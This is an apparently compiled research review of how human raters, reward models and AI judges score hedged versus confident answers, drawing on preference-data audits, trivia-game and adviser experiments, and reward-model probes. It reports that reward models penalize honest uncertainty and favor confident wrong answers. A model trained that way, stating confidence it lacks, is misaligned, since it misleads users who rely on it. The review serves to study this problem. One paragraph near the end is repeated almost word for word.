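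Two results suggest that raters may also penalize qualifications in answers that do provide some content. On Reddit, definitive answers gained 8 points, although cautionary advice made no difference. In Chatbot Arena, cautious and noncommittal framing lost 21 points, but this feature combines disclaimers with hypotheticals and claims attributed to other people. The loss may also partly reflect frustration with models that hold back when asked for sexual or harmful content. Such requests are common enough in that dataset to produce several features of their own.

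The effect of cautionary boilerplate also varies between datasets. In the Tulu 3 mixture, the seventh dataset, answers in which the model discussed being an AI and its capabilities or limits lost 20 points. In Chatbot Arena, answers in which the model said it was an AI without personal experiences or opinions lost only 3.

### Vague and concrete answers

The rater model predicted that vague answers could win if raters check specific claims but accept broad ones. In Community Alignment, however, direct answers with concrete, practical suggestions gained 36 points, and cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details lost 25. The Reddit results are closer to the prediction. Anecdotes or encouragement in place of concrete guidance gained 10 points, and leaving out measurements, exact data and links gained 7. But anecdotes may win votes because they are entertaining, and neither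 result shows whether voters checked any claims.

A model trained on these human choices may not reproduce them faithfully. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges departed furthest from human preferences on two biases, vagueness and length.

### Opinions on contested topics

Raters in PRISM disliked definitive opinions, which lost 8 points, but disliked refusals to give any opinion even more. They also favored neutral discussions of religion (+9) and substantive answers to questions about abortion (+11). Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage with the topic while staying balanced. This partly supports the earlier prediction that raters favor neutrality on contested values, although an answer that stays neutral by avoiding the topic loses that advantage.

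Not all of the descriptions are this consistent. One PRISM feature, described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone, lost 8 points, while another, described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions, gained 5. The features must differ in a way their descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures a whole feature, and recommend reading the underlying examples before relying on the description.

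### Refusals and relabelled choices

In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, a loss of 31 points. The strongest refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the answers that beat them were often unsafe. The loss therefore mostly reflects users wanting the content they had asked for, and doesn't measure how they feel about a model that admits it doesn't know a fact, such as a date.

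Reward models also appear to learn such preferences from the same dataset. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the Chatbot Arena choices and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the test.

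A developer could in principle do the same for uncertainty by finding pairs in which a rater rejected an honest "I don't know" and swapping the labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest relabelling as a possible remedy for overconfidence, but warn that it could introduce biases that nobody has identified yet.

### Hedged answers may simply be worse

Both audits report correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't tell whether a feature caused a rater's choice. Hedged answers may lose because they are less accurate, complete or relevant, rather than because they hedge.

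A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that plain answers are right 70% of the time and hedged answers 50%, independently of each other. Suppose also that raters ignore wording, pick the right answer 70% of the time when only one is right, and otherwise choose at random.

| Case | Share of pairs | Hedged answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hedged answer is right | 15% | 70% |
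| Only the plain answer is right | 35% | 30% |
| Both are right or both are wrong | 50% | 50% |

Overall, the hedged answer wins 46% of the time and the plain answer 54%. This 8-point gap is about as large as those Zhou and colleagues found, yet none of these raters dislikes hedging. A reward model trained on the choices could still learn to penalize weakeners, since the words are easier to detect than the errors. As Movva and colleagues note, a feature doesn't have to cause raters' choices for a model to learn it.

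Neither audit controls for correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, because correctness might dominate preferences on those questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. (One appendix step describes removing "subjective" rows instead, which contradicts the main text and looks like a slip.) Their figures therefore mainly concern advice, conversation and opinion, and provide little evidence about obscure facts, where the rater model predicts the worst overconfidence.

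The features also leave much of the HH-RLHF data unexplained. They predicted raters' choices with a score of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.789. The features therefore captured about 30% of the reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% in Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly reflect whether an answer is correct for its prompt. The 14-point penalty could be quite different after accounting for that.

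To settle the matter, an audit would need to compare hedged and plain answers that are equally correct, separately for right and wrong answers. If raters reject "probably 1912" as often when 1912 is wrong as when it is right, they are penalizing the word "probably" itself. If they accept the hedge mainly when the date is wrong, they are rewarding honest doubt.

### Data that score confidence against correctness

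Some newer preference data build this distinction into the instructions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data efficiently, includes a prompt that tells an AI judge to check whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The prompt treats an answer with no sign of uncertainty as confident. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a similar rubric with scores from 1 to 5, whose lower levels are:

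| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Confident and entirely wrong | 1 |
| Unconfident and entirely wrong | 2 |
| Confident, with major errors | 2 |
| Unconfident, with significant mistakes | 3 |
| "I don't know", or declines to answer | 3 |

Under this rubric, a wrong answer scores one point more if it expresses doubt, and "I don't know" scores two points more than a confident wrong answer. If a confident answer scores 5 when correct and 1 when wrong, its expected score is 5p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, where p is the probability that it is correct. That exceeds the 3 points for "I don't know" only when p is above 50%. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, the rubric gives a model a reason to abstain when it is probably wrong, but only if the judge, like the raters in the earlier calculation, notices most of the errors.

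### What changes the direction

Whether raters prefer hedging depends on the question. In HH-RLHF, one feature showed a 14-point penalty for deflecting, but raters also penalized answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests by 14 points. Deflecting is unhelpful when someone asks for a recipe, but it may be right when someone asks how to hurt a neighbor. An average over both kinds of request therefore gives little information about how raters judge deflection in either.

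The direction also depends on which answers raters compare. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, yet the two datasets produced different features. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which differed in tone and in whether they engaged with a topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in content than in style. Raters can't express a preference about refusals or weakeners if the answers don't differ in them.

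The raters' own influence is harder to isolate because the datasets also differ in their questions and answers. Movva and colleagues made the comparison fairer by having an AI judge mark the same 12 features, including expressions of uncertainty, in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. The features' effects on preference still varied widely, and some changed sign, but the reversals the paper discusses involve jokes, informal language and a critical stance, not uncertainty. Within Community Alignment, the preference for conditional answers did not differ significantly by country, age, gender, education or politics, so the near-zero average doesn't seem to come from large groups with opposite preferences canceling each other out.

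Replacing people with AI judges appears to change some preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which also uses sparse autoencoders, found that three AI judges favored answers focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. This result is only loosely related to hedging, because an answer can embrace uncertainty as an attitude to life without containing any weakeners. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also about four points less favorable than people towards answers that fulfilled sensitive requests.

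Developers often combine several of these datasets to train one model. Standard RLHF fits a single reward to all the choices and doesn't represent disagreements between raters. If one dataset rewards a refusal and another penalizes it, whether the reward model favors the refusal can depend on how many pairs each dataset contributes, or on incidental differences between their prompts that the model uses to distinguish the datasets.

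## Experiments on how people judge confident and hedged answers

Preference data record which answer the rater preferred, but the two answers usually differ in more than wording. In an experiment, researchers can change the wording themselves or check separately which answers are wrong. Results from experiments on language models and human advisers differ partly because the experiments measured different things, including quality scores, whether people noticed errors, and whether they followed advice.

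### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction changed the tone. One version told the model to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, a second group marked specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The two sets of marks gave very different shares of answers with a factual error:

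| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every mark by the crowdworkers was correct, they caught about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, over half of those in cautious answers, and one in eleven of those in assertive answers. Some marks were probably false alarms, since crowdworkers faulted cautious answers more often than ordinary ones even though the cautious answers contained fewer errors. (They tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims.)

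The researchers' own figures come from small samples. Their 300 checks covered five kinds of instruction, and the percentages match 12 errors in 59 ordinary answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. So the exact catch rates are uncertain, but a few misjudged answers can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The crowdworkers also overlooked errors they could have found without outside knowledge. They marked 2.6% of assertive answers as misrepresenting the request and 1.2% as repetitive, while the researchers marked 19.3% and 10.5%. The crowdworkers mostly missed confident errors about text supplied in the prompt, even though the summarizing prompts contained the whole article. This differs from the earlier expectation that raters would probably catch such errors.

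In the rater model, a weakener does not change the chance that a rater notices an error. If cautious wording also makes raters more suspicious, hedging gets a lower reward than that calculation suggested.

### The cautious instruction changed more than the tone

Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Raters may be rewarding confidence, but Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell which causes which, because a good answer may simply come across as more assertive. The rating form makes this second explanation more likely. For assertiveness, raters scored how assertive and persuasive each answer was on a scale labelled "Persuasiveness", and a persuasive product description is usually a good one.

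The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The researchers left refusals out when they compared error rates. A correlation that included them would partly measure how much people dislike getting no answer.

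Some cautious answers were less useful even though they weren't refusals. Cohere's Command 52B's cautious answer to a prompt asking how to make sloe gin was a disclaimer of any real knowledge of sloe gin, with instructions for making ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark that down without minding the expression of doubt.

Cautious answers got the worst scores, while assertive answers did only slightly better than ordinary ones. This resembles the preference data, where answers with weakeners were less likely to be preferred, but strengtheners gave no advantage. In both cases, hedged answers may have done worse partly because of what they left out.

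Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They call the evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too. Llama 2's answers about sloe gin show that a model can be assertive on average and still very cautious. With no instruction on tone, it gave no recipe and warned that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes were toxic. When told to be assertive, it started on a recipe but still recommended consulting a doctor before drinking any alcohol.

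### Checking an answer against a reference

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced a test set called EMBER, found that epistemic markers barely affected people's judgments of whether an answer was correct. The researchers prepared three versions of 100 answers to factual questions, one with a phrase expressing confidence (a strengthener), one with a phrase expressing doubt (a weakener) and one with neither. A different group of three people judged each version, marking every answer right or wrong against a reference answer. Their judgments were accurate 87.3% of the time with strengtheners, 87.3% without markers and 87.0% with weakeners, a difference of one judgment out of 300. Most of the AI judges in the same study, however, were biased against weakeners.

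An accuracy figure can hide some bias, because a person who rejected hedged answers more often would make more mistakes on right answers but fewer on wrong ones. But about 85% of the answers in the full test set were right, so a strong bias of this kind should still have lowered accuracy noticeably.

The two studies set different tasks, so their results don't conflict. A person with a reference answer only has to check whether the names match, and "I'm not sure, but it was Watson and Crick" matches "Watson" and "Crick" despite the hedge. Hosking's crowdworkers had no reference answer and had to judge longer answers with many claims, so tone was one of the few cues they could use without doing research.

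EMBER's human check shows that people can ignore a marker when they judge correctness against a reference, but it doesn't test whether they ignore it when they choose the answer they prefer. A rater may know that two answers are equally correct and still pick the plain one because it is easier to read.

### Relying on an answer is not preferring it

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people would act on an answer. Participants in the United States played a trivia game with an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin, which answered questions about little-known capital cities. In the first version, 25 people saw each question with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose either to rely on it or to look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When the opening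 expressed uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Other versions lasted 50 rounds, showed Marvin's whole answer and told participants afterwards how they had done. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. Each version had its own group of 25 people:

| Marvin's markers | Correct decisions, first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, last 30 rounds |
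|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners on five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Weakeners on five right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

Participants made the correct decision 97% of the time when the markers were accurate throughout. Early overconfidence had a more lasting effect than early underconfidence. However, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out careless players.

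The 76% is less worrying than it looks because about two-thirds of the answers with strengtheners were still right in those rounds, so relying on every one of them gained points on average. A player who followed the markers would have decided correctly in about 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%. In the last 30 rounds, following the markers would have been correct every time, yet participants decided correctly only 86% of the time. The early errors also affected how participants read weakeners. They relied on answers with weakeners 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the control version, even though all of those answers were wrong.

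These results don't show which answers the participants liked. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Port Vila" and then looks up the capital of Vanuatu may be grateful for the warning. When the markers were accurate, weakeners helped players avoid losing points, so players had good reason to value them. The game also had no penalty for looking things up, while a user who has to spend ten minutes doing so may be annoyed that the model didn't just answer.

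Players relied on strengtheners about as often as on plain statements, but raters in the preference data tended to choose the plain text. People find a personal claim of certainty less credible than an impersonal one, according to *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024), a paper in *Cognition*. This may help explain the difference, because many of the strengtheners in the game were personal, such as "I'm certain it's".

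### What people learn about an adviser's accuracy

Psychologists have studied how people judge confidence in human advisers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students predictions from two fictional financial advisers, who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them confidence affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge.

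In studies from 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues had participants read made-up eyewitness testimony and then learn that a witness had made a mistake. The mistake badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness, but did less harm to a witness who had been less sure.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the two results differed because participants could judge the witnesses' accuracy more easily than the financial advisers'. In their experiments, participants guessed the weights of people in photographs with help from an adviser. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and each was either right or wrong five times in a row. When participants learned the true weight after each photograph, they gave these average credibility ratings:

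| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In the first experiment, confidence raised an adviser's rating by 0.33 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 0.61 when it was wrong. As a rough estimate, if the same gaps applied to an adviser who was right only some of the time, sounding confident would improve the average rating only above about 65% accuracy. In the second experiment, confidence raised the rating for right advice by 0.14, too little to be statistically significant, and lowered it for wrong advice by 0.59, which puts the threshold at about 81%. People who found out the truth therefore had no general dislike of doubt, and they penalized confident errors more than they rewarded confident successes.

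Some participants in the second experiment got no feedback. They rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones, 3.54 to 3.20, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference to their ratings. They were in much the same position as a rater who compares two answers about an obscure date and never learns which is right.

Another group could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they earned in the experiment, but only 44% did. Confident advice made people less likely to buy it. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. People who never bought feedback moved their estimates 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure, but only 42% of the way towards an unsure adviser's. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made almost no difference to how far they moved. Since participants chose whether to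 buy feedback, buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways.

This suggests another reason why Hosking's crowdworkers missed so many errors in assertive answers. A confident tone may discourage people from checking the claims at all, as well as making them seem true.

In the group that had to pay, confidence made advice more persuasive but did not significantly raise the adviser's credibility rating. People can therefore follow a confident adviser without rating them more highly, so reliance in Zhou's game is weak evidence of which answers the same people would choose as raters.

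### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can be confident and still give uncertain advice, such as "There is a 75% chance that the home team will win." In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguished the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People rated advisers who were "not sure" lower than confident ones. But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

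Participants responded better to probabilities such as 73% or 85% than to those close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested confidence intervals, which give a range around an estimate. In all but one of those studies, people chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always significant.

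These results suggest that the form of a hedge matters for language models. "There is a 75% chance of rain" may lower a model's ratings less than "I'm not sure, but it might rain", even if the model is right equally often. Studies that group both under "uncertainty" would miss this difference. As an exception, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants disliked it when advisers who seemed confident qualified their advice with "probably", as a model does when it answers "It was probably 1912".

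Forecasts may also be a special case, because nobody can know the outcome in advance. In a talk on the credibility of experts, Rude (2023) predicted that people would find ranges more credible than single figures for random events, but less credible for facts that someone could know. If so, people who accept a range for next year's share price could still find "between 1910 and 1914" less credible than "1912" as the date of a past event. Most of the questions that researchers use to test language models for overconfidence concern facts that someone could know, so the acceptance of ranges in forecasting studies may not carry over to them.

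### Readers in different languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the first version of the trivia game with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each language pair had 45 participants, who each saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants relied on strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

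The English figure averages all three groups, so comparing it with the figure for another language partly compares different people. Comparing each person's choices in their two languages is more reliable. French speakers treated epistemic markers much the same in French and English, while German speakers relied less on strengtheners in German than in English. Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese, including weakeners. Hedging is common in ordinary Japanese, so they may see a weakener as less of a warning in that language.

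The models also hedged more in Japanese, but this does not remove the risk from answers that still contain strengtheners. Rathi and colleagues estimated that risk by multiplying how often people relied on strengtheners by how often answers with strengtheners were wrong. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, this gave 0.66 × 11.3% ≈ 7.5% in English and 0.79 × 14.9% ≈ 11.7% in Japanese. Among answers with a strengthener, the estimated chance that a user would rely on a wrong one was therefore over one and a half times as high in Japanese. The estimate holds only if people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable when they see only the opening words but less so when they know something about the subject.

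The game also measured reliance. Experiments that ask AI users for ratings are harder to find. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites two user experiments, from 2024 and 2025, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Rathi and colleagues report that in the 2025 experiment, by Xu, Song and Lee, users trusted the model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. Raters' choices reflect satisfaction more closely than reliance, so these results are evidence against a general dislike of hedging. They may not apply to a model whose hedges have little relation to its errors.

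### Expertise, time and tools

Giving people the right answer changes their judgments, but letting them search for it may not be enough. Hosking's crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and they still missed most of the factual errors. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, typically just over £13 an hour, which implies they spent a little under three minutes reading both answers and checking each for seven kinds of error.

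Crowdworkers don't always pay attention to hedges. Tao, Yeh and colleagues asked workers to score how confident various phrases sounded, from 0 to 100. They told workers to give any outright refusal to answer a 0, but some workers gave refusals 100.

Instructions can help raters judge answers even without giving them new information. The crowdworkers who marked errors in Hosking's study also scored each answer overall, and these scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than did the scores of people who rated only quality. Looking for errors first seems to make raters weigh them more heavily in their overall score. A developer could therefore change what preference data reward by asking raters to list mistakes before they choose.

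There is less evidence on expertise. Hosking and colleagues found almost five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did, but they did not score quality, so their results don't show whether careful experts would also prefer the cautious answers. To find out, researchers would have to give experts enough time and ask them to choose between hedged and plain answers that are equally correct.

 

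They found almost five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did, but that doesn't show whether careful experts would also prefer the cautious answers. To find out, researchers would have to give experts enough time and ask them to choose between hedged and plain answers that are equally correct.

In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more between predictions. A well-calibrated model would similarly vary its confidence, answering easy questions plainly and hedging on hard ones. But a rater who compares two answers to a single question can't reward this variation, because they don't see how the model answers other questions.

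## How reward models and AI judges score hedges

When a scorer (a reward model or an AI judge) replaces human raters, a small human preference about hedging could grow, shrink or reverse. Researchers can test a scorer by giving it thousands of answers that differ in only one phrase. In most of these tests, weakeners lowered the score, often by far more than human choices would justify. But the scorers in one study also favored vague answers that people disliked.

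### Scores for an unfinished sentence

Zhou and colleagues probed the OpenAssistant reward model, whose training data they had also examined. The prompt asked for the capital of a country, and the reply was one of 30 common openings, such as "I think it's". Across 183 such pairs, the average scores differed widely. The last column shows how often players in the trivia game relied on each kind of opening:

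| Opening | Average reward | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 10% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's gap of 5.89 between plain statements and weakeners means raters should choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the human data, plain text won only about 52% to 55% of such comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.1 to 0.2, at most about a thirtieth of the reward model's.

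However, the replies stopped after the opening phrase and contained no answer, so the reward model scored "I'm not sure, maybe it's" as a whole reply. Developers train reward models on complete answers, and it is unclear how they should score half a sentence. In the trivia game, the plain openings included "The answer is (A)", which looks complete. If the probe used the same openings, part of the gap may come from the reward model favoring replies that look complete. The probe suggests which way the reward model leans, but the 99.7% is weak evidence of how it would score "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Port Vila".

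The reward model scored replies with strengtheners 3.2 points lower than plain statements, even though people relied on the two about equally. It was evidently scoring something besides how certain a reply sounded.

### Complete answers with and without a hedge

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models on complete answers. They took multiple-choice questions from four test sets: arithmetic, academic subjects, factual questions with plausible wrong options, and mixed reasoning tasks. Each answer came in two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X."

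The paper proposes that a reward model with some ability on the task should rank the answers in this order: right and plain, right and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and plain. None of the five came close. The table gives simple averages over the four test sets, with the first column worked out from the average penalties in the paper:

| Reward model | Right beats wrong, both plain | Right but hedged beats wrong and plain | Wrong but hedged beats wrong and plain |
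|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper appeared. It scored the right answer higher in about 73% of pairs, but adding a weakener to the right answer cut that to 46%, which is below chance. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. The OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4 points, but its accuracy on these questions was already about chance, so it had little to lose.

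On complete wrong answers, the OpenAssistant model scored the plain version higher about two-thirds of the time. If the earlier probe's gap of nearly six points were steady, the plain version would have scored higher almost every time, so the probe's unfinished replies probably exaggerated how much this model penalizes weakeners. The three newer Skywork models scored the plain wrong answer higher more often, two of them in about 95% of pairs.

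These answers are short and all use the same hedge, so the size of the penalty may differ in a long answer with one "probably". But both versions have the same content, which removes the main weakness of the preference data, where hedged answers may have been worse for other reasons.

### Does the penalty depend on doubt?

Fein and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's scores distinguish doubtful answers from safe ones. They split the questions into those where the reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one and those where it did not, then compared its scores for plain and hedged versions of the right answer in each group. A reward model sensitive to doubt should favor the plain version less often on the questions it gets wrong.

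On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B favored the plain version every time in both groups. On the factual questions with plausible wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B favored it 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.5% when it had not. On those questions, it also scored 62.6% of hedged wrong answers above their plain versions, the only majority for hedged wrong answers in the study. Information about doubt can therefore affect the score, but it rarely outweighed the penalty for the hedging phrase.

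On arithmetic, the four newer reward models scored the hedged wrong answer higher in at most 5.6% of pairs, which goes against the earlier prediction that hedging would do best where errors are easy to check. That prediction was about raters who check answers. A reward model that reads only a final number may not redo the calculation, and its training data may include few pairs with a hedged sum.

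### Removing the penalty

The penalty turned out to be fairly easy to remove. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, before computing its score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers, did the same for plain ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that roughly represents hedging. They then took that direction out of every answer's list before scoring it:

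h_new = h − (p · h) p

The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 across individual reward models. On wrong arithmetic answers, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the hedged version higher 60.2% of the time, up from 0.7%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. When the reward models had ranked the answers correctly, they still tended to score the plain version of a right answer higher, but when they had not, most now scored the hedged version higher.

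If removing one direction nearly eliminates the penalty, the wording probably caused much of it, regardless of the rest of the answer. The corrected scores also show that the reward models contained some usable information about which answers were doubtful. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so we don't know how much more such a model would hedge, or whether it would hedge in the right places.

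### Answers with a confidence score attached

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) tested stated confidence instead of wording. The researchers took nearly 3,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They used a system prompt that asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of each answer. High scores were drawn at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

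They tried this with ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and with Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a language model whose DPO training lets it score answers too. An appendix repeats the test without the system prompt:

| Comparison | ArmoRM, prompt asks for confidence | ArmoRM, no such prompt | Tulu 2, prompt asks for confidence | Tulu 2, no such prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chosen answer: high score beats low | 97% | 61% | 60% | 62% |
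| Same rejected answer: high score beats low | 87% | 53% | 59% | 62% |
| Rejected answer with high score beats chosen answer with low score | 59% | 11% | 36% | 31% |
| Rejected answer beats chosen answer, no scores added | 8% | 8% | 25% | 25% |

With the prompt, a few characters at the end of the answer reversed most of ArmoRM's judgments. The appendix gives counts for 15 reward models, all of which favored high scores on both chosen and rejected answers when the prompt was included. Without it, the bias shrank for most of them, and two slightly or clearly favored low scores on rejected answers. So part of the effect depends on telling the reward model that the number is a confidence rating.

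Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally do not include requests for a confidence score. Raters therefore probably did not teach this preference directly. It may carry over from a general preference for answers that sound sure, or from other texts in which a higher number means a better answer. Leng and colleagues then changed the reward itself, and this report covers the results with the training experiments.

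Fein and colleagues expressed confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as numbers, and tested whether reward models favored higher labels on questions they got right. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and about zero for the OpenAssistant model. So Skywork-Llama-8B partly tracked whether confidence was deserved when the answer stated it as a label, even though it heavily penalized the phrase "I'm not entirely sure".

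### AI judges that already have the answer

AI judges might read a hedge more sensibly than reward models do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gave five of them the EMBER task on which people had barely reacted to markers, judging answers against a reference. For answers that originally came from GPT-4, the judges accepted these shares as right:

| AI judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, weakener | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, weakener |
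|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

A weakener cost Llama-3-8B 47.2 points of accuracy on right answers, GPT-4o 19.0 and Llama-3-70B only 3.0. GPT-4-turbo went slightly the other way.

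With GPT-4o as the judge, adding a weakener lowered the chance of acceptance by 19 points if the answer was right and by 6.5 points if it was wrong. The plain version was therefore more likely to be accepted, however likely the answer was to be right. Training a language model on these verdicts would not reward it for keeping weakeners, even on its worst guesses. The effect was smaller on answers that originally came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where weakeners lowered the acceptance of right answers by 6.6 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 25.8 points with Llama-3-8B.

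The choice of weakeners probably adds to these losses. The researchers sampled phrases according to how often models had used them in earlier work, and one common phrase was "I cannot provide a definitive answer". A judge could reasonably read that as declining to answer, even when a name follows it. "Probably" might lead to smaller losses.

In the pairwise part of the test, the judge picked the better of a right and a wrong response to an instruction, with 823 such pairs:

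| Where the marker is | GPT-4o picks the right answer | Llama-3-8B picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Weakener on the wrong answer | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Weakener on both | 93.1% | 78.9% |
| Strengthener on the right answer | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Weakener on the right answer | 88.3% | 46.8% |

GPT-4o was much steadier here than when it scored single answers. Strengtheners also counted against an answer, though less than weakeners did. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in the OpenAssistant reward model's scores.

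In ordinary use, most pairs of answers are closer in quality than a right answer and a wrong one, and wording can matter more when quality is similar. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's answers. Llama-3-70B was one of the least biased judges when it had a reference answer, so low bias when checking answers against a reference doesn't guarantee low bias in an open comparison.

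The five judges date from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones were generally less affected, so the exact losses may not apply to the judges developers use in 2026. Changing the judge's prompt helped in some cases but did not remove the bias. Fein and colleagues still found the problem in newer reward models, so recent training does not by itself solve it.

### Scorers that favor vague answers

The findings so far concern weakeners, but Bharadwaj and colleagues studied vagueness. A specific answer to a question about the health benefits of exercise might be that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague answer contains no weakener, but says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

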